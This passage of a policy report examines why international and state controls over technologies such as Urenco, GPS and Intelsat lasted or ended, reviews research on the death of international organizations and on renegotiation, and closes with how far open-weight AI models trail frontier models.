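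The German utilities wanted to leave too, especially after their government decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power. The Netherlands had preferred to keep the existing structure, but in May 2013 it also decided to sell. The Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013) attributes this change to the other owners' plans to sell.

*Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) argued that a sale was unlikely to help anyone build a bomb. Governments rather than shareholders control the classified technology, and a separate company, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), holds it. In principle, Urenco's own staff cannot see inside the centrifuges they operate. Private companies already owned the German third of Urenco and had not challenged this arrangement. But government supervision had failed in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan stole Dutch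 centrifuge designs that later turned up in Pakistan, Libya and Iran.

The Dutch wanted more protection before they would sell. They asked for government rights to approve shareholders, strip them of votes, veto later share sales and dismiss directors who created a security risk. The other owners and possible buyers replied that nobody would want shares on those terms.

Talks continued for three more years, and *Deelnemingenbeleid rijksoverheid* (2016), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, describes how they ended. The three governments agreed on a package of laws in the summer of 2016, but Germany insisted on a corporate structure that ruled out a stock market listing and needed every shareholder's support. On October 13, E.ON and RWE refused to support it, mainly because they wanted the option of a listing. The minister therefore could not send his bill to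 parliament, and ownership is still split in thirds, 56 years after the treaty.

Urenco had a market-minded government, determined sellers, a need for cash, and competitors that together held about 70 percent of the world market. It still was not sold, because any government or shareholder could block the sale. This consensus rule slowed Urenco's privatization, just as a similar rule slowed Intelsat's satellite purchases.

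The treaty has survived, but it has not settled what Urenco's technology may be used for. On June 29, 2026, Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked it to help restore production of reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the treaty bars Urenco's joint plants from making such material for weapons but does not stop Britain from building a separate military plant. The partners' best way to block such a plant would be to use their votes in ETC, which supplies the centrifuges.

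The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Urenco had to cooperate because Britain had reserved the right, when the company was founded, to use the technology for national defence. The International Panel on Fissile Materials could not establish whether anyone wrote that reservation down at the time. Britain is now moving towards a use that many people probably assumed the arrangement excluded, although the committee, the shareholders and the treaty text have not changed.

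### GPS and Eutelsat

The US military has run the Global Positioning System (GPS) since the 1970s and provides its signal for free. President Reagan promised free civilian use in September 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. The index in the Congressional Record's *Space Policy* lists an item from September 26, "U.S. Will Give World Its New Air Navigation System", which is almost certainly about GPS. In 2000 President Clinton ended the practice of deliberately making the civilian signal less accurate.

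The United States has continued to operate GPS despite the collapse of the Soviet Union, its original adversary, and the arrival of Russian, European and Chinese systems. GPS does not depend on customers who might switch to those systems. A receiver only receives a signal, so an extra user costs nothing and would be difficult to charge, and the armed forces would need the satellites even if no civilian used them. GPS also shows that a government can open a technology to everyone and still operate it.

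Eutelsat lies between the arrangements that ended and those that lasted. Its member states privatized it in 2001 but kept a small treaty body to oversee its public duties. In late 2025 it raised about €1.5 billion in new capital. Eutelsat (2025) reports that the French state contributed €749 million and the British government €163 million, together about three-fifths of the total. France now owns 29.65 percent of the company and Britain 10.89 percent, a combined 40.54 percent.

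This is only a partial return of state ownership, because the two governments together still lack a majority and the other former members have not come back. Britain got its stake indirectly, by backing OneWeb, a satellite internet company that went bankrupt in 2020 and merged with Eutelsat in 2023, as Outlook Business' *Sunil Mittal's Bharti Group Joins French Govt* recounts. The new money is for low-orbit satellites and a planned European constellation, and the article calls Eutelsat a rival to Starlink. The states returned because they wanted a new capability, and there is no sign that Eutelsat had neglected its old duties.

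### Which causes survive

Free-market policy and the prospect of sale revenue were not enough to end state control of the weather satellites or Urenco. They seem to lead governments to consider a sale more reliably than to complete one. The loss of a geopolitical motive doesn't reliably end control either, since state control of GPS outlasted the Cold War, but it explains the end of the radio and CoCom controls fairly well. The people who ended those two controls saw little purpose in them beyond a particular conflict.

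Rivals still matter where they take away the income that funds a system. Intelsat, Inmarsat and USEC all depended mainly on revenue from customers. The weather satellites and GPS rely on appropriations, so a foreign competitor does not threaten their budgets in the same way. Urenco also depends on customers, but it kept its technology competitive.

The British government wanted to sell Urenco, a modern, profitable company, and American officials wanted to sell USEC, an ageing one. Old equipment therefore explains less about why governments wanted to sell than the contrast between the two companies suggests. It had more effect on what was left of American enrichment after the sale.

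Slow decisions can weaken shared control or help preserve it. They hurt Intelsat and Inmarsat because the same signatories had to agree on both investments and public duties. At Urenco, the board makes the business decisions and a treaty committee deals with security and ownership, so the committee's members could obstruct a sale without crippling the company.

A dominant member's change of mind can undo international control if that member can act alone. The United States could end Intelsat's monopoly by licensing a competitor at home. Britain wanted to sell its share of Urenco at least as much as the United States wanted to end that monopoly, but it had no comparable way to bypass its partners.

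The comparisons also suggest a cause that is not among the seven: an arrangement can last because politically influential users need a continuous supply. Weather forecasters, the US armed forces and the maritime regulators behind Inmarsat's distress service are such users. But federal agencies were among Landsat's main users when the government gave it up, and the Navy lost its radio monopoly despite needing radio. Perhaps Landsat's users could tolerate interruptions better, and the Navy did keep most of its coastal stations. Such explanations are easy to find once the outcomes are known, so these cases cannot also test the idea.

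Twelve cases are very few for seven causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them. Chance alone could also produce a pattern as strong as the one for free-market policy. Suppose none of the seven causes had any effect and each was present in half of all arrangements. A given cause would still have about a 14 percent chance (37/256) of appearing in at least six of eight cases. If the causes were independent of one another, the chance of at least one of the seven doing so would be about two in three.

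The cases are not independent either. Intelsat, Inmarsat and Eutelsat had similar structures and overlapping owners, and all became companies between 1999 and 2001. Musey's *Dollars And Sense*, an analysis for investors written soon afterwards, treats them as a single wave transforming the satellite industry. Counting them as one case would be almost as reasonable as counting them as three. Six of the other nine cases concern the US government's own programmes.

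A small set of cases is more useful for refuting general claims than for measuring causes. Landsat shows that a government can take back what it has handed to a company, and Urenco shows that private shareholders can coexist with treaty control for half a century, but neither case shows how often to expect the same result elsewhere.

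## Statistical studies of how treaties, international bodies and state ownership end

To measure how often international organizations end, political scientists have counted endings across whole populations of them. The main data cover organizations with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. Many scholars used to assume that these almost never end, because they are expensive to set up and their staff resist closure.

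*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) challenged that assumption with data on nearly every such organization founded since 1815. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre 2022) separated large organizations from small ones. An earlier paper, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra 2020), looked for the causes of survival in a smaller sample. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) studied economic organizations and added a category for "zombies", which still exist but do very little.

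| Study | Organizations | What counts as an ending | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 founded 1815–2005, followed to 2015 | Dissolution, expiry, ten years of inactivity, merger, or replacement by a substantially different body | 39% |
| Dijkstra and Debre | 534, from 1815 to 2014 | Fewer than three members, no full meeting in ten years, or no secretariat; replacement and merger do not count | 26% |
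| Debre and Dijkstra | Sample of 150, from 1815 to 2014 | The same, with replacement and merger counted separately | 24%, plus 17% replaced or merged |
| Gray | Economic organizations since 1950 | Judged by level of activity | About 10% dead, nearly 38% zombies |

Successors account for most of the difference between the first two totals. Of the 218 organizations that ended in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 61 had a successor and 40 merged with another organization. Members dissolved 58 outright and let 48 fall into disuse. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, including the European Coal and Steel Community in 2002. Most founding treaties have no end date, so that low number does not show that sunset clauses are harmless.

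Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2024, *Governance abhors a Vacuum*) examined 26 major organizations that had ended and found that legal arrangements and assets carried over in 21 cases.

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, the organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years. That matches the median for the cases of unwinding, but both figures exclude arrangements that are still operating. Of the 24 organizations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

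### Which organizations last

International organizations have ended more often in periods of upheaval. About 25 percent of existing organizations ended in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s. The share fell to 5 percent in the 1980s and rose to 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each characteristic of an organization raises or lowers its risk of ending at any given age, holding the others fixed. Her coefficients imply that technical and scientific organizations had about a 40 percent lower risk of ending than economic ones. Security organizations had a nearly 80 percent higher risk than economic ones if replacements and mergers are not counted as endings. She suggests that a security organization loses its purpose when the geopolitical situation changes, whereas countries need common postal rules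 or units of measurement whoever is in power.

Organizations with more members have also survived more often. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) reports that 40 percent of organizations with fewer than ten members ended between 1939 and 1949, compared with 15 percent of those with more than 20. In the calmer years from 1968 to 1978, the figures were 15 percent and zero. This may be partly because successful organizations attract members. But Forethought's proposed AI project would have nine founding countries and a security purpose, which would put it in two of the groups that have ended most often.

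Some of her other estimates are less reliable. The 2018 paper reports that European organizations were seven times as likely to end as global ones, but the raw shares are much closer, with 41 percent of all regional organizations and 28 percent of global ones having ended. The model also includes a variable for whether membership is open to all states, which is true of 94 of the 110 global organizations. This overlap makes it hard to separate the effect of open membership from the effect of being global. The model's coefficients also imply that restricting membership lowers the risk of ending, which is the opposite of the paper's stated conclusion.

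### Staff and flexible treaties

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether the design of an organization affects its survival. They drew a sample balanced by region and policy field, and added prominent organizations such as the United Nations and NATO if the draw had missed them. By 2014, 36 of the 150 organizations had died, 16 had been replaced and nine had merged into others. Organizations with more than 50 staff were less likely to die, and no other factor in their models reliably predicted death. They argue that this is because a large secretariat can broker compromises between members and has jobs to defend.

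The data on staff are weaker than this result suggests. Exact numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the other 50 had ended. When Debre and Dijkstra found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, they coded the organization as small. An obscure organization that ended could therefore be coded as small partly because little had been written about it, which would exaggerate the benefit of size. They also checked whether organizations shrink before they end, and found that few moved between the two groups.

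The larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Dijkstra and Debre call an organization major if it had at least 50 staff, strong powers such as binding arbitration, or half of the world's states as members. About 10 percent of major organizations had died, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. Only one of the 49 organizations with at least 300 staff had died. After checking individual records, Dijkstra and Debre raised the number of dead major organizations from 16 to 21, or about 14 percent, which is still well below the share for minor ones.

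Debre and Dijkstra found that none of their four measures of treaty flexibility predicted whether an international body survived. They recorded whether each founding treaty let members withdraw, left the mandate imprecise, allowed majority voting, and contained either an amendment procedure or a sunset clause. They tested these because Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, has argued that states are less likely to break agreements that allow for uncertainty.

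That result is weak evidence about sunset clauses in particular, because the study combined them with amendment procedures in one yes-or-no variable. If amendment procedures prolong an organization's life by letting members repair it, and sunset clauses shorten it by providing a way to end it, combining them could hide both effects. With only 36 deaths, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

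The two research programmes also disagree about war. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of armed conflict between members, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organizations' death rates peak around the world wars. The first result concerns whether an organization's members fought each other in a given year, while the second concerns turmoil across the whole international system. A world war can end an organization by cutting off its funds and travel, even if its members stay at peace.

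### When members leave

A member's withdrawal does not necessarily endanger an international organization. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a conference paper by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, finds that an organization is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leave. The League of Nations had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in 1946.

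The paper also finds that organizations tend to survive the departure of the dominant state in their region. Many of these states later return, often after the organization has reformed. This does not prove that such an exit is harmless, because powerful states may be more likely to negotiate reforms and return when the organization was worth saving anyway. The data end in 2014 and 2015, so they miss the withdrawals of the past decade. They also cover only formal exits, which excludes cases such as the United States ending Intelsat's monopoly while remaining a member.

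### From a death rate to a chance of survival

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 2020 article gives death rates per decade for different periods, which can be used to calculate an organization's chance of surviving a given time. If a share d of organizations ends each decade, and this rate stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − d)^(t/10). At the 1999 to 2016 rate of 6 percent per decade, an organization would have a 94 percent chance of surviving 10 years, about 88 percent for 20 years, and about 78 percent for 40 years.

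| Period that supplies the rate | Ended per decade | Survive 10 years | Survive 20 years | Survive 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2016 | 6% | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| 1989–1998 | 18% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 1939–1949 | 27% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

The choice of period affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, and the rate at which organizations end is not constant. An organization would have about a 61 percent chance of lasting 40 years if three of those decades were like 1999–2016 and one was like 1939–1949. If advanced AI upset the balance of power between states, the rate from the calm period would be the wrong one to use.

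An organization's risk of ending is highest in its first three decades and levels off at around 50 years. From 1939 to 1949, 55 percent of organizations less than ten years old ended, twice the overall rate. In the upheaval after the Cold War, however, only 10 percent of young organizations ended, compared with 18 percent of all organizations.

The average risk of ending can fall as a group of organizations ages, even if no individual organization becomes safer. Suppose half of all new organizations are fragile, with a 30 percent risk of ending per decade, and half are sturdy, with a 5 percent risk. The group loses 17.5 percent of its organizations in the first decade but only about 11 percent of those remaining in the fifth, because most of the fragile ones have gone by then. In this example, a fragile AI treaty body would still face a 30 percent risk each decade, however long it had survived.

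These rates count mergers and replacements as endings, so they overstate how often cooperation ends altogether. They also understate how often organizations stop doing their job.

### Survival without control

Gray's data include nearly four zombie economic organizations for every dead one. She found that the active ones tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and set policy on their own. She also notes that an organization can stop doing its original work and persist by taking on a different mission. Most datasets would count that as survival, even if nobody still does the work its founders intended.

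A newer version of Gray's scheme has four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. The United Nations University published it in August as a guide for policymakers (UNU, 2026). Gray judges each organization by comparing its meetings and activities with its own past, which helps to distinguish a temporary lull from a lasting decline.

Studies can disagree even on basic facts, such as whether an international body is still active. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, drawing on Gray, writes that the Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and became active again in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre write that it has not met since 2007, and count it as dead although it still has a secretariat.

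Intelsat is harder still to classify. In a footnote, Dijkstra and Debre exclude it from their list of deaths because it appears in the underlying data as replaced or absorbed. In their main text, however, they name it and an African coffee organization as two major organizations that died through privatization. Either label is defensible, because the treaty body gave up its satellites in 2001 but still meets and has a secretariat. Euratom would count as alive throughout, even though its supply monopoly has been lightly used.

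Few organizations in these datasets ever owned a strategic technology. One of the nearest parallels is the European Commission for the Danube, founded in 1856 to keep the lower river open to shipping. It had its own ships, police and courts, and could issue binding rules without its members' approval. It also collected tolls, and borrowed against them when a war in 1866 left it nearly bankrupt. Its powers and income helped it survive financial crises, but could not protect it from a great power that wanted the river for itself. Germany stopped cooperating with it in November 1936 and declared it dissolved in August 1940. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the countries along the river and set up a new regime without the Western powers. The similar commission for the Rhine, which stayed under Western control, still operates.

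### State ownership

Economic research on state ownership has mostly examined what happens after it ends. William Megginson and Jeffry Netter surveyed this research in 2001 and concluded that privatized companies usually become more efficient and more profitable. They also warned that governments may sell their healthiest companies first, which would make privatization look better than it is. Nor do a company's profits show whether it still performs a public duty. For example, USEC's managers could have raised its profits by undermining the Russian uranium purchase.

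Research on natural resources addresses more directly how long state ownership lasts. Roberto Chang, Constantino Hevia and Norman Loayza describe cycles in which governments nationalize a resource, privatize it and later nationalize it again. They explain the cycles by a trade-off between equality and incentives, since public ownership spreads the income more equally but weakens the incentive to produce. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found that governments were more likely to nationalize oil between 1960 and 2006 when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

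Unlike most of the technologies in the historical cases, oil can bring in enormous profits, which a government can seize along with the wells. Landsat never made such profits, and USEC's did not last. AI companies might make profits on that scale, and a government that took them over for the money could want to keep them for reasons unrelated to safety.

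## Theories of why control is given up or kept

Economists and political scientists have several theories to explain why organizations end, which counting how often they end does not do. The four that bear closely on the historical cases concern competition with a supplier that charges everyone the same price, cost-cutting by private owners, agreements between parties whose power changes, and the growth of government in a crisis. The last predicts that governments will keep control, so it is a useful check on the others.

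### Uniform prices and rival suppliers

Governments often want a pooled operator to charge all its users the same price, although some cost far more to serve than others. Users who are cheap to serve then pay more than their service costs, and the surplus covers the losses on the expensive ones. This works only while the users who pay the surplus cannot switch to another provider.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite organization carries 80 units of traffic on busy routes at a cost of $1 each, and 20 units on quiet routes at $6 each. Its total cost is $200, so it breaks even at $2 a unit. A rival then offers service at $1.75, on the busy routes only. As customers leave, the organization's break-even price rises:

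| Busy-route units it still carries | Total cost | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $200 | $2.00 |
| 40 | $160 | $2.67 |
| 10 | $130 | $4.33 |
| 0 | $120 | $6.00 |

Each price rise gives the remaining busy-route customers another reason to leave. The rival could make a profit even if it spent $1.50 on each unit, 50% more than the organization does. A real satellite system also has large fixed costs, which would make the price climb faster.

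The spiral requires a single price, rivals that can choose their customers, and no other source of money for the quiet routes. Changing any of these stops it. In the example, a levy of $1 on every unit of busy-route traffic, whoever carries it, would raise $80, exactly enough to keep the price on quiet routes at $2.

Critics of private schools and hospitals worry about the same sorting of users. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, describe the fear that private schools paid with public vouchers would avoid children who are expensive to educate and leave them to the remaining government programmes. They think more research is needed to determine whether that fear is justified.

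This theory explains the end of a uniform price better than the end of public ownership. A government could let its operator charge $6 on quiet routes, or cover the loss with tax money, and keep the operator in public ownership either way. The theory also assumes that the $6 cost is fixed. If quiet routes are expensive only because the operator runs them badly, a rival might serve them for less, and the users the uniform price was meant to protect would gain from competition.

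### Cost cuts that a contract cannot prevent

Hart and colleagues examine when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a company. In their model, a contract describes the basic service but cannot cover everything that might come up later. Whoever controls the facility decides anything the contract doesn't cover.

The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after its own costs. The net gain to society is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

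A private owner can cut costs without permission, so he keeps all of the savings, c(e), and ignores the harm to quality, b(e). He has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and in the model he receives half of β(i), the gain from it. A public manager needs approval for both changes, so the harm from a cut reduces what he can gain from it. The government can also replace him and still use part of his ideas, so he receives only λ/2 of the total, c(e) − b(e) + β(i), where λ is the share of the gains that depends on him personally. Compared with what would be best for society, the private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public manager does too little of both.

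For an invented example, take a safety service whose manager could dismiss a backup crew or improve the equipment, and let λ be one half:

| $ million | Dismiss the backup crew | Improve the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Saving or benefit | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to quality | 9 | 0 |
| Manager's effort | 3 | 3 |
| Net result for society | −2 | +5 |
| What a private owner receives, before effort | 10 | 4 |
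| What a public manager receives, before effort | 0.25 | 2 |

The private owner makes both changes, and society gains $3 million. The public manager makes neither, because each would bring him less than his effort costs. Private ownership is better here despite the harmful cut. But if the improvement were worth only $5 million, the private owner's half would no longer cover the cost of his effort. He would dismiss the crew without making the improvement, society would lose $2 million, and public ownership would be better.

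Hart and colleagues prove more generally that public ownership is better when the harm from cost cuts nearly cancels the savings, provided that either quality improvements matter little or public managers have almost as much reason to make them as private owners do. Private ownership is better when cost cuts do little harm, or when there is little to cut and public managers have weak incentives. In the model, costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower.

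The duty to keep a complete Landsat record fits the model well. The government owned the satellites and EOSAT operated them, but Hart and colleagues point out that the right to use a facility may matter more than owning it. EOSAT could save money by recording only land that someone had ordered images of, and nobody in 1985 could have listed the places that scientists would want to compare in 2005. A contract could have required a certain number of images each season, as Congress later wanted, but it could not have covered every choice about what to record. The model assumes that the harm from a cut never exceeds the savings. The harm from a missing image might well exceed them, which would strengthen the case for public operation.

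EOSAT also made data handling cheaper, as the model predicts. But Landsat only illustrates the theory, because foreign ground stations caused part of the gap in the archive and the government's broken funding promises caused much of the other damage. By contrast, a contract can specify most of what matters about Inmarsat's distress service, so private ownership poses less of a risk.

Hart and colleagues also argue that a government can respond to a threat sooner if it controls a dangerous technology itself. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once. If a company owned the nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait until the company clearly broke its contract, which might be too late. Hart and colleagues would still let companies manufacture weapons, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform.

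The model identifies which arrangement serves the public better, but governments may choose the other one. Its basic version assumes a government that acts entirely in society's interest. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption and find that corruption leads to too much privatization, because a buyer can pay a larger bribe for a facility than a replaceable manager can pay for a job. Patronage leads to too little privatization, because politicians can reward supporters with public jobs. Neither version covers a government that neglects its own facilities, as the US government did with its enrichment plants.

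Better contracts might also solve part of the problem. *Contracting on Time* (2005) shows that parties can get efficient investment from a series of renegotiated fixed-term contracts, or from a perpetual contract that either side can end with notice. Inmarsat's 2025 agreement, which IMSO can end on five years' notice, resembles the perpetual contract. But notice gives a government little protection if the harm takes longer than five years to appear.

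### Agreements that a stronger party reopens

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described what he called the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A foreign mining company can demand generous terms before it invests, because it could build elsewhere. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it, so the host government can insist on a larger share.

States can be in a similar position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states together get 10 a year from cooperating, and that without an agreement state A would get 1 and state B would get 5. If they split the extra 4 equally, A gets 3 and B gets 7. A then develops its own technology and could get 4 alone. It can now credibly threaten to leave. Cooperation adds only 1 to what they would get separately, and splitting that equally would give A 4.5 and B 5.5. If A could get 6 alone, the two would get 11 in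 total without cooperating, so no division of 10 could give each state at least what it would get alone.

A shift in power is therefore more likely to change the terms of an agreement than to end it. Intelsat's other members accepted an American majority in 1964 and removed it in the permanent agreements, and the organization lasted another 28 years. In the model of Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, power has a limited effect on cooperation if states can compensate one another with side payments. Without these payments, cooperation is generally inefficient. Compensation also requires trust, and Fearon (1995) argues that states may be unable to commit credibly to a bargain they both prefer. In the example, A might offer to accept 3 forever, but B has no reason to believe that A will keep its word.

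States that foresee such a shift in power may design the agreement to account for it. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts rules that make leaving difficult. A rising power should therefore prefer an easy exit, and its partners a difficult one.

### Why a longer future can delay agreement

Earlier theorists of cooperation thought that a long future helps states cooperate, because a state that cheats has more to lose from years of retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that states must first agree on terms. If they expect the agreement to last, better terms are worth more and a year's delay matters less, so both sides have reason to hold out for them.

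In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. State 1 gets x a year under the deal it prefers and y under the other, and state 2 gets 1 minus that amount. Until one side gives in, they pay yearly costs of c₁ and c₂ for having no agreement. If r is the rate at which they discount the future and they do not settle at once, the average delay in years is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

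Fearon's example sets x at 1, y at 0 and both costs at 5. Compared with having no agreement, the better deal is worth 6 a year and the worse one 5. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the average delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. At 5 percent, the same formula gives an average delay of two years and a 39 percent chance of agreement within the first year. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium, and the model also has faster ones.

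Fearon's model allows only two deals. He acknowledges that if states can offer any compromise in between, it is unclear in theory whether a long future causes delay. When several countries negotiate, a country can also be discouraged from holding out by the risk that the rest will go ahead without it. His evidence is mainly examples, because it is hard to measure how much governments discount the future. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for instance, negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired.

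Intelsat's history fits Fearon's argument fairly well. Its founders signed provisional agreements within two years, but the permanent ones did not take effect until 1973. The larger number of members could also explain the longer talks. If Fearon is right, governments could agree on a temporary AI body more easily than on a permanent one, but they would face the harder bargain when the temporary agreement expired.

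### Planning to renegotiate

In *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002), Barbara Koremenos uses the international coffee agreements to argue that states can keep cooperating when power shifts by agreeing to limited terms and renegotiation clauses. In the invented example, a five-year term would let state A ask for more at a scheduled conference without first threatening to leave, and would limit how long either state could be stuck with a bad bargain.

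Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, describes limiting an agreement's duration as a kind of insurance. States do it more when they are uncertain about the future and dislike risk, and less when it is burdensome. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* adds that renegotiation is less useful when outside events make it hard to tell how an agreement is working. Over 80 percent of the economic agreements in the random sample in Koremenos (2016), *The Continent of International Law*, have an end date, although most treaties that establish international organizations do not.

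Governments can keep a control in place past its original end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

A party can also leave an agreement because experience shows that it favors the other side. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that favors one side, but the parties learn which side only as disputes arise, and either can leave at any time. Such agreements can end too early or last too long. Vague terms prolong an agreement by slowing this learning, while clear precedents can end it sooner by showing one party that it is losing.

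States also reopen agreements for reasons other than changes in power. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, find that states renegotiate when they learn more about the legal and political consequences of what they signed. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing institutions also influence the duration states choose for their agreements. The coffee case is open to dispute. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, agree that the arrangement adapted to change, but conclude that it eventually failed because some countries stayed outside it and its members wanted different things.

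A more basic difficulty is that whenever a state wins better terms, an observer can always infer that it must have become stronger. Fearon avoids this circularity by defining a state's power as how little it would lose without an agreement. A researcher could estimate that loss before the talks begin, though governments have good reason to misrepresent it.

### The ratchet

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government expands during a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but remains permanently larger than it would have been without the crisis. He thought this happened because officials and beneficiaries defend new programmes, courts accept emergency measures as precedents, and the public gets used to a larger government.

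The size of government after a crisis should be compared with the size it would have reached without the crisis. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency has 100 staff and would have grown to 110 in ten years. A war raises the number to 200, and it falls to 130 by the tenth year. The ratchet accounts for 20 of the 30 additional staff, since the agency would have added the other 10 anyway.

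American history offers some support. Federal spending was about $0.7 billion in 1916, peaked at over $18 billion in 1919, and settled at around $3 billion in the mid-1920s. Prices had risen by about 60 percent, so real spending was still roughly two and a half times its 1916 level. Governments can also put emergency laws to new uses. In March 1933, President Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to close the country's banks.

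The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the crisis. Part of the higher spending in the 1920s paid for interest on war debt and veterans' benefits, which are costs of the war and do not show that officials had kept new powers. Voters might have wanted a larger government even without the crisis. Many emergency controls also ended, including the Navy's radio monopoly.

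The ratchet and unwinding can both occur when an organization survives but loses a particular power. IMSO lost four of its five original duties over Inmarsat, then took on oversight of more satellite companies and a ship-tracking system. The Navy lost its radio monopoly but kept most of its coastal stations and eventually gained permanent authority to carry commercial messages. Control can also outlast the organization. Congress dissolved the corporation that administered the rubber contracts while the buyers still had to keep their plants available. Measuring only staff and budgets would therefore miss some losses of control and overstate others.

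### Predictions that would tell the theories apart

| Theory | When the change should come | What should change | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform pricing | After rivals take the cheap users | The price or subsidy for expensive users | The operator keeps its cheap users, but governments still abandon the uniform price |
| Incomplete contracts | After a private operator takes over | Quality falls where contracts are vague and holds where they are precise | Vague duties survive as well as precise ones |
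| Shifting power | When one party's alternatives improve | Terms move in that party's favor | Terms move in favor of a party whose alternatives have worsened |
| Ratchet | Little changes after the crisis | Staff, budgets and legal powers stay above their earlier trend | They return to that trend |

Different theories fit different stages of Intelsat's history. President Reagan allowed separate satellite systems in 1984, four years before the first private rival launched a satellite and the first transoceanic fibre cable opened. Uniform pricing cannot explain his decision, because it came before most of the competition. Shifting power fits better, since a powerful member with a large home market could act alone, but free-market policy explains the decision equally well. The pricing theory is more plausible for the members' 1999 decision to privatize, because rivals had by then taken much of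 the traffic on busy routes.

IMSO and Inmarsat agreed to delete the vague promise to serve remote areas from their contract, while the precise distress duty remained. This seems to support the theory of incomplete contracts, but that theory is about an owner who lowers quality while keeping to the contract. A proper test would need records of Inmarsat's service to remote areas before 2008.

The ratchet and shifting-power theories also imply different things about how a control ages. Under the ratchet theory, officials and beneficiaries entrench themselves, so the control should become harder to remove. Under the shifting-power theory, members' alternatives keep changing, so each decade brings another chance that one of them will want to leave. Older international organizations have a lower death rate, but this doesn't settle the question, because the early loss of fragile organizations could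 also explain it. A better test would follow individual organizations and record whether attempts to remove a power become rarer or fail more often over time.

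## How far the historical cases carry over to frontier AI

Intelsat had existed for 24 years when its first private rival, PanAmSat, launched a satellite. The Soviet Union set up a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but Forethought notes that it stayed small. An AI project would probably have much less time before it faced a rival. Some of its likely competitors publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and these trail the best private models by months.

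### How close the rivals are

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the private one.

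Other estimates use different tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on hacking tasks and simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days since a private model first reached the best open model's score on a general index.

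| Source | Capability | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models released in the first half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
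| Raschka | General | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

These figures may understate the gap. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies do not always release their best systems. But even if the true gap were twice the 2026 estimates, a rival would reach the leader's current level in little more than a year.

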